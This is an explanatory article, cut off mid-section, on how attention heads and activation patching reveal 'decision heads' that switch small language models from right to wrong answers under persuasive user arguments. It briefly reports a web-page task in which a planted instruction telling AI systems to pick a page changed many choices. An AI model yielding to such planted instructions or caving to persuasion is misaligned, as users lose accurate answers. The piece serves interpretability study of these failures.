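# Copying heads in transformers: how attention picks an answer, and what that shows about reasoning

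## How an attention head can move an answer from the question to the output

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. A transformer contains hundreds or thousands of small units called attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Some of them, called copying heads, pass on what they find at the place they attend to with very little change. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a few copying heads can have a very large effect on the letter it gives. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a misleading argument turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. It traces much of the switch to one or two "decision heads" in each of four models, and concludes that these heads copy an option and do not work out the answer. This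 does not settle whether the model as a whole reasons about the options. Judging that requires knowing what a head can do, and a head has few parts and uses easy arithmetic.

Take an ordinary question with four options:

> What is the capital of Australia?
> A. Sydney
> B. Melbourne
> C. Canberra
> D. Perth
> Answer with one letter.

### A vector at every position

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave the model Chinchilla a prompt in which "Sociology" was split into two tokens, "Soci" and "ology", while each of the letters A to D was a single token.

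A lookup table, the embedding, then supplies a vector for each token: a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there the text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the vector at a position and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. If $r_i^{(\ell)}$ stands for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

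$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_h o_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $o_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information through it. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, so 5,120 heads use the same channel.

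An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists retrieving facts among the things MLPs often do, so MLPs may well supply the link between Australia and Canberra. But the model has to output the answer's letter at the last token of the prompt, the options appear earlier, and only attention heads can move information from one position to another.

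### From the last position to a letter

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_x = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_y e^{z_y}}$$

Here $z_x$ is the logit of token $x$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues therefore measured a component's effect on the right letter's logit relative to its average effect on the logits of all four letters.

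The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, so the logit of "C" is itself a sum, with one contribution from the embedding and one from each head and each MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out this decomposition in full. It allows a researcher to ask how far one particular head raised "C" directly. (A head also acts indirectly, by changing what later components read.)

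### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head has four matrices of its own. With three of them it makes three short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, from the residual stream $r$ that reaches its layer: a query $q_i = W_Q r_i$ at the position where it will write, and a key $k_j = W_K r_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V r_j$ at every position it may read. The dot product of query and key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

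$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. To say that a head attends to a token is to say that the token gets a large weight. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, and its fourth matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

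$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these steps can be separated into two parts. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. The value and output matrices matter only through their product, $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it attends to a token. To show that the split is real, they imagine running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights fixed. In a model made only of attention heads, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens, because all the non-linearity was in computing where to attend.

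The split between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors, as seen in the tiny models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes the head attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at". The OV circuit then writes the same thing in both cases, because it has no access to the word the head is attending from. So the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

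These formulas omit some details. Models rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. In Llama 3 and many other recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Most models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens. The rotation hardly matters for these heads. When Sun and colleagues removed it from their decision heads, the option that received the most attention stayed the same in at least 94 per cent of prompts.

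### What an option's tokens cannot contain

The sums above run only over $j \le i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the tokens of "A. Sydney" can reflect the question, but no layer can add information to them from the later lines for Canberra or Perth. The line for Perth and everything after it can reflect all four options.

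Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters four-option questions about a passage, with the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69 per cent with the passage first and 55 per cent with the passage last. The last token can attend to everything in both orders, but when the options come before the passage, their vectors cannot reflect it. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, showed almost no gap. Ok and Lee then kept the passage first and blocked only the attention from option tokens to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42 per cent. That is lower than with the passage last, so the intervention itself probably caused part of the fall. Even so, the experiments make it likely that these models do much of their matching of evidence to options at the option tokens, before the final token is involved.

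Sun and colleagues put the misleading argument between the question and the options in their prompts, so the option tokens can carry information from both the question and the argument.

### A worked example

Suppose a single head at the last token of the Australian question attends only to the line break at the end of each option, and its value vectors have three numbers each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the output matrix and the unembedding together make the head's contribution to a letter's logit equal to the dot product of the head's averaged vector with that letter's own value vector.

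| Option | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution to the letter's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney | 0.69 | 0.10 | (1, 1, 1) | −0.6 |
| B. Melbourne | 0 | 0.05 | (1, −1, −1) | −0.8 |
| C. Canberra | 2.77 | 0.80 | (−1, 1, −1) | 2.2 |
| D. Perth | 0 | 0.05 | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.8 |

The exponentials of the scores are about 2, 1, 16 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives the weights. The weighted average of the value vectors is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.7), close to Canberra's vector but a little shorter. Its dot product with Canberra's vector is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.2. This is the logit for C, and the other three logits are calculated in the same way. If every other component contributed equally to the four logits, a softmax over them would give C a probability of 86 per cent.

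If an earlier part of the model changes the keys so that Sydney's line scores 2.77 and Canberra's 0.69, the weights on A and C swap. The average becomes (0.7, 0.8, 0.7), the logit of A rises to 2.2, that of C drops to −0.6, and A now has the 86 per cent probability that C had before. The head's matrices and all four value vectors are unchanged, so changing where the head attends is enough to change the answer.

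With these vectors, each letter's logit is four times its attention weight, minus one. The OV side of the head therefore keeps the ranking set by the attention weights. If Sydney and Canberra get 0.45 each, the head writes an equal blend of the two, and A and C get equal logits. The options compete only in the softmax over scores, which exaggerates leads. Doubling all four scores raises Canberra's weight from 0.80 to 0.98.

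A real head spreads some of its attention over other tokens, and its value vectors vary a little from prompt to prompt. Its output is added to those of thousands of other components.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, the first copying heads studied closely, continue a repeated sequence, which is a simpler task than answering a question. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and the model, having given its letter, starts to spell out the city and has just written "Can". An induction head at that position attends to the "berra" in option C and raises the logit of "berra". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which has added to each position a record of the previous token. The key at "berra" therefore carries the information "preceded by Can", and the query at the new "Can" matches it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains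 that a single layer could not do this because "berra" and the second "Can" initially have no information in common.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output raises that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as predicting later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

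In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues later found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word rather than individual tokens. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama 2, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), disabling induction heads does most harm to the prediction of later tokens, whereas learning a task from a few examples suffers more from disabling function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads that standard tests identify as induction heads account for only 60.8 per cent of a model's gain from in-context copying. Most of the remainder comes from related heads that have almost no effect when tested one at a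 time, so methods that rank heads by their individual effects can miss them.

### Computing the answer or passing it on

An induction head chooses what to copy by matching tokens, but that isn't enough to pick Canberra out of four Australian cities. In the worked example, the answer depends on the four attention scores, and very different computations could have produced them.

The head may compute the answer itself, even though its OV circuit only copies. In that case, the query at the last token might represent something like "capital of Australia", the key on each line might represent facts about one city, and their product would determine for the first time which city fits. Alternatively, earlier layers may already have scored each option against the question, on the option's own line, and the softmax then selects the highest score. Or the choice may be complete before the head acts,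 in which case the last token already represents "the third option" and the head finds the matching line. The causal mask limits where a completed choice can be represented. Sydney's line comes before Canberra's, so it cannot represent that Canberra is the better answer. A comparison of all four options has to happen on Perth's line, which comes last, or after it, or in the head's own softmax.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, give some reason to expect an early choice. They trained simple linear classifiers on the residual streams of two models. At the line break after the last option, before the request for an answer, the classifiers could predict from the middle layers which option the model would choose. They could predict the output letter only later. A classifier's success shows that the information is present at that point, but not that any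 head uses it.

Sun and colleagues ask whether a head computes or copies, but a head can do both, with one circuit copying while the other computes. A more precise question is whether, when one head determines which letter the model outputs, its query-key products determine which option is right or pick up a choice that other parts of the model have already made.

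## Finding the heads that fix the answer: activation patching

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and it is hard to tell from their weights which ones matter for a given answer. Sun and colleagues searched for them with activation patching. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced a single internal activation with its value from a run on another prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. The method grew out of causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

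### Three runs and a swap

*PatchLens* (2026) introduces the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model continues with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to get a baseline. In a third run, again on the Colosseum prompt, the researcher overwrites one activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each head and MLP shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer.

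An older method, ablation, overwrites the activation with zeros. This removes everything the activation carries, including that the text is English or that the sentence is about a place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the swap because the choice of the other prompt controls what changes. Swapping in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, while activations from an English sentence about the Louvre show where it handles the landmark.

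For the Australian question, one prompt could include a passage arguing for Sydney and the other could leave it out. Suppose the model answers C without the passage (the clean run) and A with it (the persuaded run). The researcher saves every head's output from the clean run, then repeats the persuaded run many times, each time replacing one head's output with its saved clean output. The other components still process the argument for Sydney, so if the answer returns to C, that one head's clean output was enough to undo the argument's effect.

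Sun and colleagues call the average size of this recovery the restoration score:

$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\,p_{\text{correct}}\big(x_i^{\text{pers}};\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x_i^{\text{clean}})\big) - p_{\text{correct}}\big(x_i^{\text{pers}}\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a head or an MLP layer, $a_c$ is its output, $x_i^{\text{clean}}$ and $x_i^{\text{pers}}$ are the two versions of prompt $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over all prompts. A score of 0.47 means the swap raises the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average.

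### The persuasion task

The questions come from NQ2, a set of 489 factual questions with four options each. Every question has one designated wrong option and nine passages arguing for it, three each appealing to logic, credibility and emotion. The prompt is a short conversation that begins with a system instruction to put factual accuracy before agreeing with the user. The user asks the question, the assistant promises in a scripted reply to answer with a single letter, and the user then lists the options. In the clean version, the user first says that they have no preferred answer. In the persuaded version, they first argue for the wrong option and say they are sure the model will agree. The two versions differ in the user's declared belief as well as in the argument.

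| Model | Right answer in the clean run | Switched to any wrong answer | Switched to the option argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 47% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 34% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57% | 54% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got right in the clean run. All four models are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for today's strongest systems.

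Sun and colleagues repeated the work on a second task, in which the model picks the best of four web pages for a search query. One page contains an added instruction telling AI systems to choose it. The instruction changed 31 to 59 per cent of the models' choices.

### One or two heads in each model

Most heads and MLP layers had restoration scores near zero. In three of the models, one head stood well above the rest. (L17H24 is head 24 in layer 17, and the numbering of layers starts at zero.)

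| Model | Leading head | Place in the model | Gain, in percentage points | Gain from the next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17H24 | 18th of 32 layers | 47.28 | 12.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29H11 | 30th of 48 layers | 65.72 | 12.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H19 | 19th of 32 layers | 36.42 | 11.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 25th of 36 layers | 36.10 | 28.36 |

These heads are 56 to 69 per cent of the way through their models. Sun and colleagues call them mid-layer heads. The 11 to 18 layers after them can act on the heads' output.

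The effect is less concentrated in Qwen. Swapping the third-ranked head raises the right answer by 21.86 points and swapping the fourth raises it by 15.82, so there is no obvious cutoff for decision heads. Sun and colleagues count the top two, L24H31 and L24H29. Swapping both at once raised the right answer by 79.69 points, well over the total of about 64 from swapping each separately.

On the web-page task, L17H24 again led in Llama, gaining 32.19 points to the next head's 12.24, and L18H19 again led in OLMo. In Gemma, L29H11 fell to second behind L28H6. No single head stood out in Qwen, where the best gained 14.43 points and the tenth best still gained 7.65. Swapping Qwen's two decision heads together gained 47.63 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. The evidence for a single dominant head is good in Llama and OLMo and a little weaker in Gemma. In Qwen, the evidence supports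 a pair of heads, and testing heads one at a time would badly underestimate their joint importance.

### Which answers the scores describe

The scores come from a small, selected part of the data. Sun and colleagues first kept the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly in the clean run. With nine arguments each, these made 1,179 pairs of prompts. For each model, they then kept only the pairs in which the model switched to the option argued for and its chosen option led every other by at least 10 percentage points both before and after the switch. This left 277 pairs on 64 questions for Llama, 142 pairs for Gemma, 373 for Qwen and 483 for OLMo.

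The 10-point margin guards against small numerical differences between graphics cards, which sometimes changed the answer when two options were almost level. But across all 489 questions, Llama had switched to the option argued for 1,156 times, so the filters removed about three quarters of these switches, along with every argument that failed. The remaining cases are clear switches on relatively easy questions, where a swap can restore the most probability to the right answer. Where an argument has failed, the right answer is already ahead, so a swap can add little. A gain of 47 points therefore measures how far one head can reverse a clear switch, not how much the head contributes to Llama's answers in general. Hesitant answers might depend on a wider set of heads.

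An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Llama's average gain of 47.28 points could come from every pair gaining about 47, or from half gaining about 94 and the rest nothing. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effects of connections inside the small model GPT-2 separately for each input and found that the same connection's effect varied widely. They recommend recomputing results on resampled data to see how stable they are. Sun and colleagues resampled their questions, and their 95 per cent interval for L17H24 runs from 42 to 53 points, well above the next head's interval of 10 to 15. The interval for Gemma's leading head, measured on only 40 questions, runs from 52 to 79. These intervals make the ranking of the leading heads convincing, but they describe only the average effect, so they cannot establish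 Sun and colleagues' claim that the heads' effect persists across all samples.

### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) uses definitions from causal analysis to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. The total effect is the change in the output when the head's activation changes and everything after it reacts. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value, leaving only the direct path from the head to the unembedding. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

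*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output in the final residual stream. It subtracts the component's output from the corrupted run's final residual stream, adds the component's output from the clean run, and converts the result to logits. Later components can't respond to the swap because they have already run.

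The restoration score measures a head's total effect, so a high score does not show that the head writes the answer directly to the output. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found a head with a large total effect that acted mostly through other heads.

Total effects also cannot be added up, because the same influence counts towards several heads' scores. After L17H24, the two highest-ranked heads in Llama are L30H27 and L31H1, in the last two layers. In the clean run, both could read what L17H24 had written, so restoring their clean outputs also restores some of its influence. Heads in layers 14 and 15 are also in the top ten, and their scores may come from their effect on L17H24.

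### Later layers that compensate

Total effects can also be too small, because later layers may compensate for the change. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual statements, replacing the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. At middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the top answer's logit. If a layer had added 10 to that logit, replacing its output might lower the logit by only 3. Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which raised the logit more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less.

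Restoring a head can set off the same reaction in reverse. When the clean output of L17H24 raises the right letter, late MLPs may push it back down. If they do, the published restoration scores are too low, because they measure only the net result.

More recent work shows that layers partly cancel each other even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, OLMo and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.) The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which contain the decision heads of Llama, Gemma and OLMo.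 The next layer cancelled some directions and reinforced others, so part of what L17H24 writes may disappear one layer later. The head's total effect includes that loss, but a direct effect calculated from its output alone does not.

### Restoring and corrupting

Sun and colleagues put clean activations into a persuaded run, which tests whether those activations are sufficient to bring back the right answer. To test which activations are necessary, a researcher can do the reverse, putting persuaded activations into a clean run to see which replacements break the right answer.

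Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two simple circuits. In the first, the model gives the right answer only if heads A and B both work. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so restoring can miss heads that work only together. In the second, either head is enough. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does no harm because the other remains, so corrupting can miss heads that have a backup. The first circuit is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* that if the output does not change, the relevant information lies elsewhere.

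Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap. Let $Y(x, h)$ be the probability of the right answer when the prompt is $x$ and one head's output comes from run $h$, with $c$ for clean and $p$ for persuaded. Restoring measures $Y(p,c) - Y(p,p)$ and corrupting measures $Y(c,c) - Y(c,p)$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves what they call the interaction:

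$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,p) - Y(p,c) + Y(p,p)$$

In an invented example, the right answer has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the persuaded run. Restoring the head raises 0.10 to 0.57, while corrupting it lowers 0.90 only to 0.80. The head's effect is therefore 0.47 when measured by restoring and 0.10 when measured by corrupting, and the interaction is −0.37. The head can bring back the right answer, but in the clean run other components support that answer well enough without it.

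How often this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by both methods. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. For prompts that differed more it was around 0.5, and in a larger GPT-2 it fell to 0.10. Sun and colleagues' prompts differ by a whole persuasive passage, so corrupting heads in the clean run might well produce a different list. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that corrupting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than corrupting 26 important ones. As with Qwen's pair, the heads' separate scores were a poor guide to their combined effect.

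### Probabilities or logits

The restoration score is a difference in probability, and the same change in an option's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises the probability from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or from 27 to 73 per cent, depending on where it started. A head that raises the logit slightly more than another can therefore seem far more important if it moves the option through the middle of the range. Sun and colleagues also report the change in logits. L17H24 has almost four times the effect of Llama's next head in probability, but only 2.4 times in logits (3.09 against 1.31). In Gemma the ratio falls from 5.3 to 2.8. The same heads lead on both measures, so the finding holds, but the gap looks larger in probability.

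Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Two heads in this model are known to make the right name less likely. In the corrupted run that name's probability averaged only 3 per cent, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 points on average, and one of the two heads went undetected. The difference between the two names' logits has no such floor, and measuring it revealed both heads. In Sun and colleagues' persuaded runs, the model also already favours a wrong answer, so the right answer's probability has little room to fall when a harmful head is restored.

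Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, but they warn that a swap can appear to help just by disrupting the model. The model strongly favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run, so any disruption that makes the options more equal also helps the right one. With four options, making them all equally likely would raise the right answer's probability to only 25 per cent. The leading heads' average gains of 36 to 66 points are too large to be explained this way, but some of the gains of around 10 points further down the lists could be.

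### What the pair of prompts leaves out

Patching detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts, so even small choices about how to corrupt the prompt can affect the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in their sentences, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name. When they changed the earlier names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. In their test of factual recall, adding random noise to the subject's tokens gave a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacing the subject with a similar one.

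Sun and colleagues' two prompts contain the same question and options. If a component retrieves the fact that Canberra is the capital equally well with and without the argument for Sydney, swapping its output changes nothing, so its score is zero. The same is true of a component that detects the multiple-choice format. The scores therefore identify the components through which persuasion changes the answer. Other components may still be essential to answering the question in both runs.

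### Combinations that no prompt produces

In a patched run, the clean output of L17H24 enters a residual stream that otherwise reflects the argument for Sydney. Each part can occur on a real prompt, but perhaps no real prompt would produce both together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside their usual range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, because the expected answer then appears for the wrong reason.

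Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by planting such hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. An activation's distance from its usual range was a poor guide to this dependence. A better test was to hold all later neurons within their normal ranges and check whether the model still gave the new answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions failed this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent failed on a grammar task, but only with a method that searches for an effective direction after excluding the one that normally carries the information. Sun and colleagues swapped whole head outputs without searching for a direction, so hidden pathways probably explain little of their result. However,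 the test often misses unusual combinations of individually normal values.

### Carrying the answer and finding it

Even a perfect patching experiment could not show whether a head compares the options itself or passes on an earlier comparison. The clean output of L17H24 comes from a run in which the 17 layers before it processed a prompt without the argument for Sydney, so restoring that output also brings in the results of those layers' computation. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that a large effect under patching does not show that the ability lies in the patched component's own weights.

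Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a head can seem to carry more specific information than it does. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Moving the head's output from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but moving in the output from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34. The head had therefore carried something general about the context rather than the instruction to add, which the repair within a single problem did not reveal.

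Every swap used to compute the restoration score is between two versions of the same question. These swaps show that a decision head's clean output can restore the right letter. To find out whether the head selected that letter, we need to separately swap where it attends and what it reads there.

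## What it means for a head to copy

With $W_{OV}$ for the OV circuit, a head's output at the last token $T$ is a weighted sum:

$$o_T = \sum_{j \le T} \alpha_{Tj}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

The matrix acts on each position separately, so its result for Canberra's line cannot depend on Sydney's line. A comparison between the options can affect the sum only through the attention weights $\alpha_{Tj}$, or through one of the vectors $r_j$ if an earlier layer has already compared them and stored the result there.

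A head copies if, given its attention weights, its output carries the identity of the item it attends to and adds no comparison between items. Every head meets the second condition, because no OV circuit can compare positions. Experiments have to test whether the output identifies the attended item, rather than only signalling that the text contains a list, and whether the vectors the head reads are free of earlier assessments of the items. If the vector on Canberra's line meant "third option, well supported" and the OV circuit passed on both parts, the head's output would contain an assessment as well as an identity.

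### Tokens, meanings and option identities

The simplest thing a head can copy is a token, as induction heads do. Feucht and colleagues devised a test to distinguish these from heads that copy the meaning of a word. They gave models a sequence of random tokens ending in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), then repeated the sequence but stopped after "w". They took one head's output at the token just before the second "w" and put it into a run where different random tokens had replaced the whole first sequence, including "waxwing". If the probability of "ax" rose, the head's output must have contained more than the next token, "w". When they used random tokens in place of the word, the largest effect was at most a third as big, so these heads were not simply carrying several tokens at once.

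The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", token-copying heads attend to its first token, "window", while meaning-copying heads attend to its last, "ane", where the model could already have combined the tokens into a whole word. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 meaning-copying heads in Llama 2 from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the concept while the receiving prompt still determined the language.

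Decision heads instead copy a code that identifies an option. Sun and colleagues found that these heads attend mainly to the newline at the end of each option. The newline token is the same after Sydney as after Canberra, so copying the token would not help the model choose between them. But earlier layers have added to each newline the code for the option it ends. This code looks much the same from one question to the next, so it stands for "the third option" or "C" rather than for Canberra the city. The labels always ran from A to D in order, so we can't tell from the experiments which of the two it stands for.

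The decision heads' role in persuasion does not depend on a name, such as "Sydney", that they could copy from the argument. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the names in the arguments with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. These arguments persuaded the models less often, but when they succeeded, the same decision heads had the highest restoration scores in all four models.

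### Four clusters in three dimensions

Sun and colleagues collected the outputs of L17H24, Llama's decision head, from clean and persuaded runs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first three directions accounted for 84.5 per cent of the variance and the fourth for only 1.9 per cent. For the other models' decision heads, the first three directions accounted for 70 to 81 per cent.

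Within these three dimensions the outputs form four clusters, one for each letter the model chose, near the corners of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). When an argument succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option argued for; otherwise it stays where it was. Before the head acts, the residual stream at the last token shows little of this pattern in these three dimensions. But they were chosen to fit the head's output, so the model's choice could already be present in other directions.

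The value vectors in the worked example, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), are also the corners of a tetrahedron. Any four vectors at equal distances from one another form one, and they need exactly three dimensions. The geometry therefore shows that the head's output is close to one of four distinct signals. A head that worked out the answer from the evidence could use the same four signals, so the tetrahedron alone is not evidence of copying.

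It does make a more precise version of patching possible. Let $P$ be the projection onto the three directions. Sun and colleagues split the difference between the clean and persuaded outputs into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it, and added each part separately to the persuaded run:

$$a^{\text{inside}} = a^{\text{pers}} + P\,(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{pers}}), \qquad a^{\text{outside}} = a^{\text{pers}} + (I - P)(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{pers}})$$

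The table gives the average change in the right answer's probability, in percentage points, on the persuasion task.

| Head | Whole output | Inside the subspace | Outside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L17H24 | +47.41 | +50.41 | −0.36 |
| Gemma L29H11 | +65.91 | +79.96 | −0.84 |
| OLMo L18H19 | +36.41 | +33.75 | +0.97 |
| Qwen L24H29 | +28.00 | +29.10 | +0.06 |
| Qwen L24H31 | +36.01 | +37.48 | +0.04 |

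Almost all of each head's influence on the answer passes through three directions out of several thousand. The remaining 15 to 30 per cent of the variance in its output has next to no effect when changed alone. In Gemma, restoring the inside part raises the right answer 14 points more than restoring everything. The outside part must therefore work against the right answer once the inside part is in place, even though it does little by itself. (Changes in probability need not add up, because the softmax and the later layers are not linear.)

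### What the option tokens already carry

Sun and colleagues checked whether the four signals exist before the head acts by examining the tokens it reads. Only three directions in a token's vector can reach the three output directions through the OV circuit, so they projected the option tokens onto those three input directions. The tokens of the four options already formed four clusters. This is better evidence for copying than the clusters in the output, because it shows that the option's identity is already in the tokens the head reads and the head does not have to create it.

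They then applied the OV circuit to the average vector of each option's tokens and compared the result with the head's average output when the model chose that option. For L17H24, the cosine similarity was above 0.99 for matching options and much lower for the others. Some of this agreement is guaranteed because the head's output is an average of transformed token vectors, weighted by attention. If nearly all of the attention goes to one option, the output has to resemble that option's transformed tokens. The test mainly confirms that the head attends to the option the model chooses, and that the code for "third option" is stable across questions.

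The picture is less tidy in the other models. Matching options always have the highest similarity, but how high it is, and how far the mismatched options fall below it, varies between heads and tasks. Sun and colleagues also measured how compact the clusters are with the Davies–Bouldin index. For each pair of clusters, the index divides the sum of their average radii by the distance between their centres. It then takes the worst pair for each cluster and averages the results, so a low number means tight, well-separated clusters. On the persuasion task the figures were:

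| Head | Clusters in the head's output | Clusters in the tokens it reads, after the OV circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama L17H24 | 0.369 | 0.227 |
| Gemma L29H11 | 0.380 | 2.129 |
| OLMo L18H19 | 0.745 | 0.389 |
| Qwen L24H29 | 0.623 | 1.312 |
| Qwen L24H31 | 0.502 | 0.802 |

In Gemma, the radii of two neighbouring clusters add up to about twice the distance between their centres (a ratio of 2.129). It is often hard to tell from a single token read by Gemma's head which option the token belongs to, yet the head's output is almost as clear as Llama's. The head may be averaging over several tokens of an option, which could cancel their differences and leave only what they share. Another possibility is that Gemma's tokens carry further information along these directions, in which case the head could more easily pass on something other than identity. The claim that the head copies an option-identity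 code from a single position fits Llama very well, but for Gemma it holds for the option as a whole and not for each token.

### Changing only where the head attends

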